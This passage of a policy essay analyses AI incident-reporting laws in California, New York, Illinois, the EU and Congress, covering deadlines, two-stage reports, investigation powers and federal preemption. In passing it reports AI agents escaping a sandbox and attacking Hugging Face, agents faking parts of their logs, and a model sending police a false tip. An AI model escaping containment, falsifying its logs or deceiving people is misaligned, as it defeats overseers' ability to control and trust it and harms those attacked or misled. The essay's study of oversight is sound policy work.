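Another objection to all these laws is that they cover the wrong models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that changes its strategy as it goes. Newsom made a similar point about small models when he vetoed SB 1047. Lowering the 10^26 threshold would not solve the problem, because the developer of a downloaded model usually cannot see what people do with it. The victim of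 such a worm, or a security researcher who finds it, is much better placed to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore have a good case for independent reporting, but as an addition to the developers' duty, because outsiders could not report an escape that happened entirely inside a company.

### Three days, fifteen days or two stages

New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours for a report where California allows 15 days. Getting a report twelve days earlier matters if somebody can act on it in that time. Thieves with enough computing equipment can run a stolen model at once, and a second company with the same flaw in its servers remains exposed until somebody warns it. But the engineers who know the facts are often also the ones trying to contain the incident, and what they believe on the third day may turn out to be wrong a week later.

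Splitting the report into two stages largely answers that objection. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would hinder containment, the law should require only a simple notice at first, with a fuller report once the company has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it. They think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have relaxed deadlines, and that only a small group of the most severe ones needs a rapid response. SB 1047 would have required something like the early notice but not the fuller report.

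The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, already works in stages. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company must then send updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code allows

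- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

It makes sense that a theft has a shorter deadline than a death, because a warning about a theft can still prevent harm, and working out whether a model contributed to somebody's death may take a while. SB 53 treats the two events in the opposite way.

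California may now adopt a shorter deadline than the 72 hours in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. On November 18, 2026, his office announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency developed them in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES. They would expand incident reporting and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

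The effect of a 48-hour deadline depends on when it starts. In the earlier example of the stolen weights, SB 1047 would have required a report by Tuesday, but the company didn't confirm the theft until Thursday. If California kept SB 53's word "discovering", and a court took that to mean confirmation, a 48-hour deadline would expire on Saturday, four days later than SB 1047's. Unless California also changed the definition of an incident, the company would not have to report the theft at all.

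A reporting deadline does not help while a company is unaware of an incident. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all the delay came before the company knew, so a 72-hour limit could have shortened it by only a few days.

OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has proposed a change that could reduce this kind of delay. In August 2026 it asked California to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Under SB 1047, a company could postpone its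 deadline by leaving its alerts unread, and a monitoring duty would fix that weakness. But unless the state also widened the definition of an incident, a company might detect another breach like the one involving Hugging Face within an hour and still have no duty to report it.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay. Kimura also conceded that such protections may be necessary. His objection is weaker if the requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as SB 53's heaviest duties do. It hardly applies to a duty only to report, since a short notice costs almost nothing to write.

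### What officials can do with a report

Developers and members of the public send their reports through a confidential portal that Cal OES lists on its Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page. SB 53 does not give the office power to question developers' engineers or inspect their records. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes how to sort incident information by urgency as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also says that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least some specialist knowledge.

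A date and a short description would not have told even an expert how worried to be about the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, drawing partly on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. Their list includes

- how hard the sandbox was to escape;
- what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how the models' safeguards differed from those of public versions;
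- how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack, and to warn those affected;
- whether similar incidents had come before;
- when and under what safeguards the company planned to restart testing.

A company could not answer most of these questions within 72 hours, so it makes sense to ask for the answers in a second report. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because officials often cannot tell in advance which details will matter.

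Investigators also need evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. The federal guidance, though voluntary, goes further by calling for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the system runs again. Tamper resistance is particularly important because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. If a company has only the faked version, investigators will not learn what happened even if the law compels the company to hand over its records.

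Asking for more detail in the reports increases the legal risk to the companies that write them. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Other companies will have noticed that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office about its 80 losses of control and that the office is now suing it.

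Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, so that a company does not suffer for finding a problem first. That could work for minor failures and near misses, but not for a stolen model or an agent still attacking somebody, because officials need to know whom to call. For grave incidents, the state could bar the use of the report itself as evidence but still let prosecutors prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. That would protect companies less than CIRCIA protects the victims of cyberattacks, but more than SB 53, which gives AI developers no such protection.

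A report is also of little use if the state that receives it doesn't share it. Arnold and Llerena argue that states lack the expertise and resources to deal with national security threats alone, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal AI use. They want states to pass information to the federal government, share selected information with allies such as the United Kingdom, and warn other companies that may have the same weakness. Four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how this exchange works in detail, and a state cannot know whether a warning reached everyone who needed it.

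The November recommendations would give California a stronger response to a report by letting the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Officials could then act on an early report of a runaway agent, provided they understood the system well enough to know what to switch off. A shutdown order would not help with stolen weights, because the thieves would ignore it.

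Bailey's (2026) report for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, and the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* both support laws that make companies disclose more. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. This is a reasonable defence of a light law, but it depends on the law producing evidence, and a reporting duty that excludes most thefts and escapes will produce very little.

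### Amendment in California, replacement in Washington

California's Legislature cannot take up the recommendations until December 7, 2026, when members return and can introduce new bills. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener will not write the state bill because he has won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation.

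Congress could make the state's changes pointless. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on incident reporting and two other subjects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

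*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a different version that would set a national minimum and let states keep any law "more protective" than the federal one. The full text has not appeared. Applying this test to incident reports could be difficult. Suppose the federal law required companies to report every theft of model weights within 15 days, while New York still required reports within 72 hours but only if somebody had been hurt. New York's rule would be faster but cover fewer thefts, so it is unclear which would protect people more. A sensible answer would be to compare the rules incident by incident, keeping New York's deadline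 when somebody was hurt and applying the federal rule to other thefts.

In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues for one national standard because companies struggle with conflicting state rules and definitions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replies that a three-year freeze would stop states from responding to new risks, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's argument is weaker for incident reporting than for most AI rules. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way and ask for nearly the same few facts, so a company could meet the shortest deadline and send almost the same report to each state. His argument will be stronger if the states widen their definitions separately.

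The Trump administration has also tried to restrain state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the President nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

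Political pressure has stopped at least one state reporting bill. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a Utah state office within 15 days. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

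The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may still act faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). New York's and Illinois's 72-hour rules take effect on January 1, before the new members take their seats.
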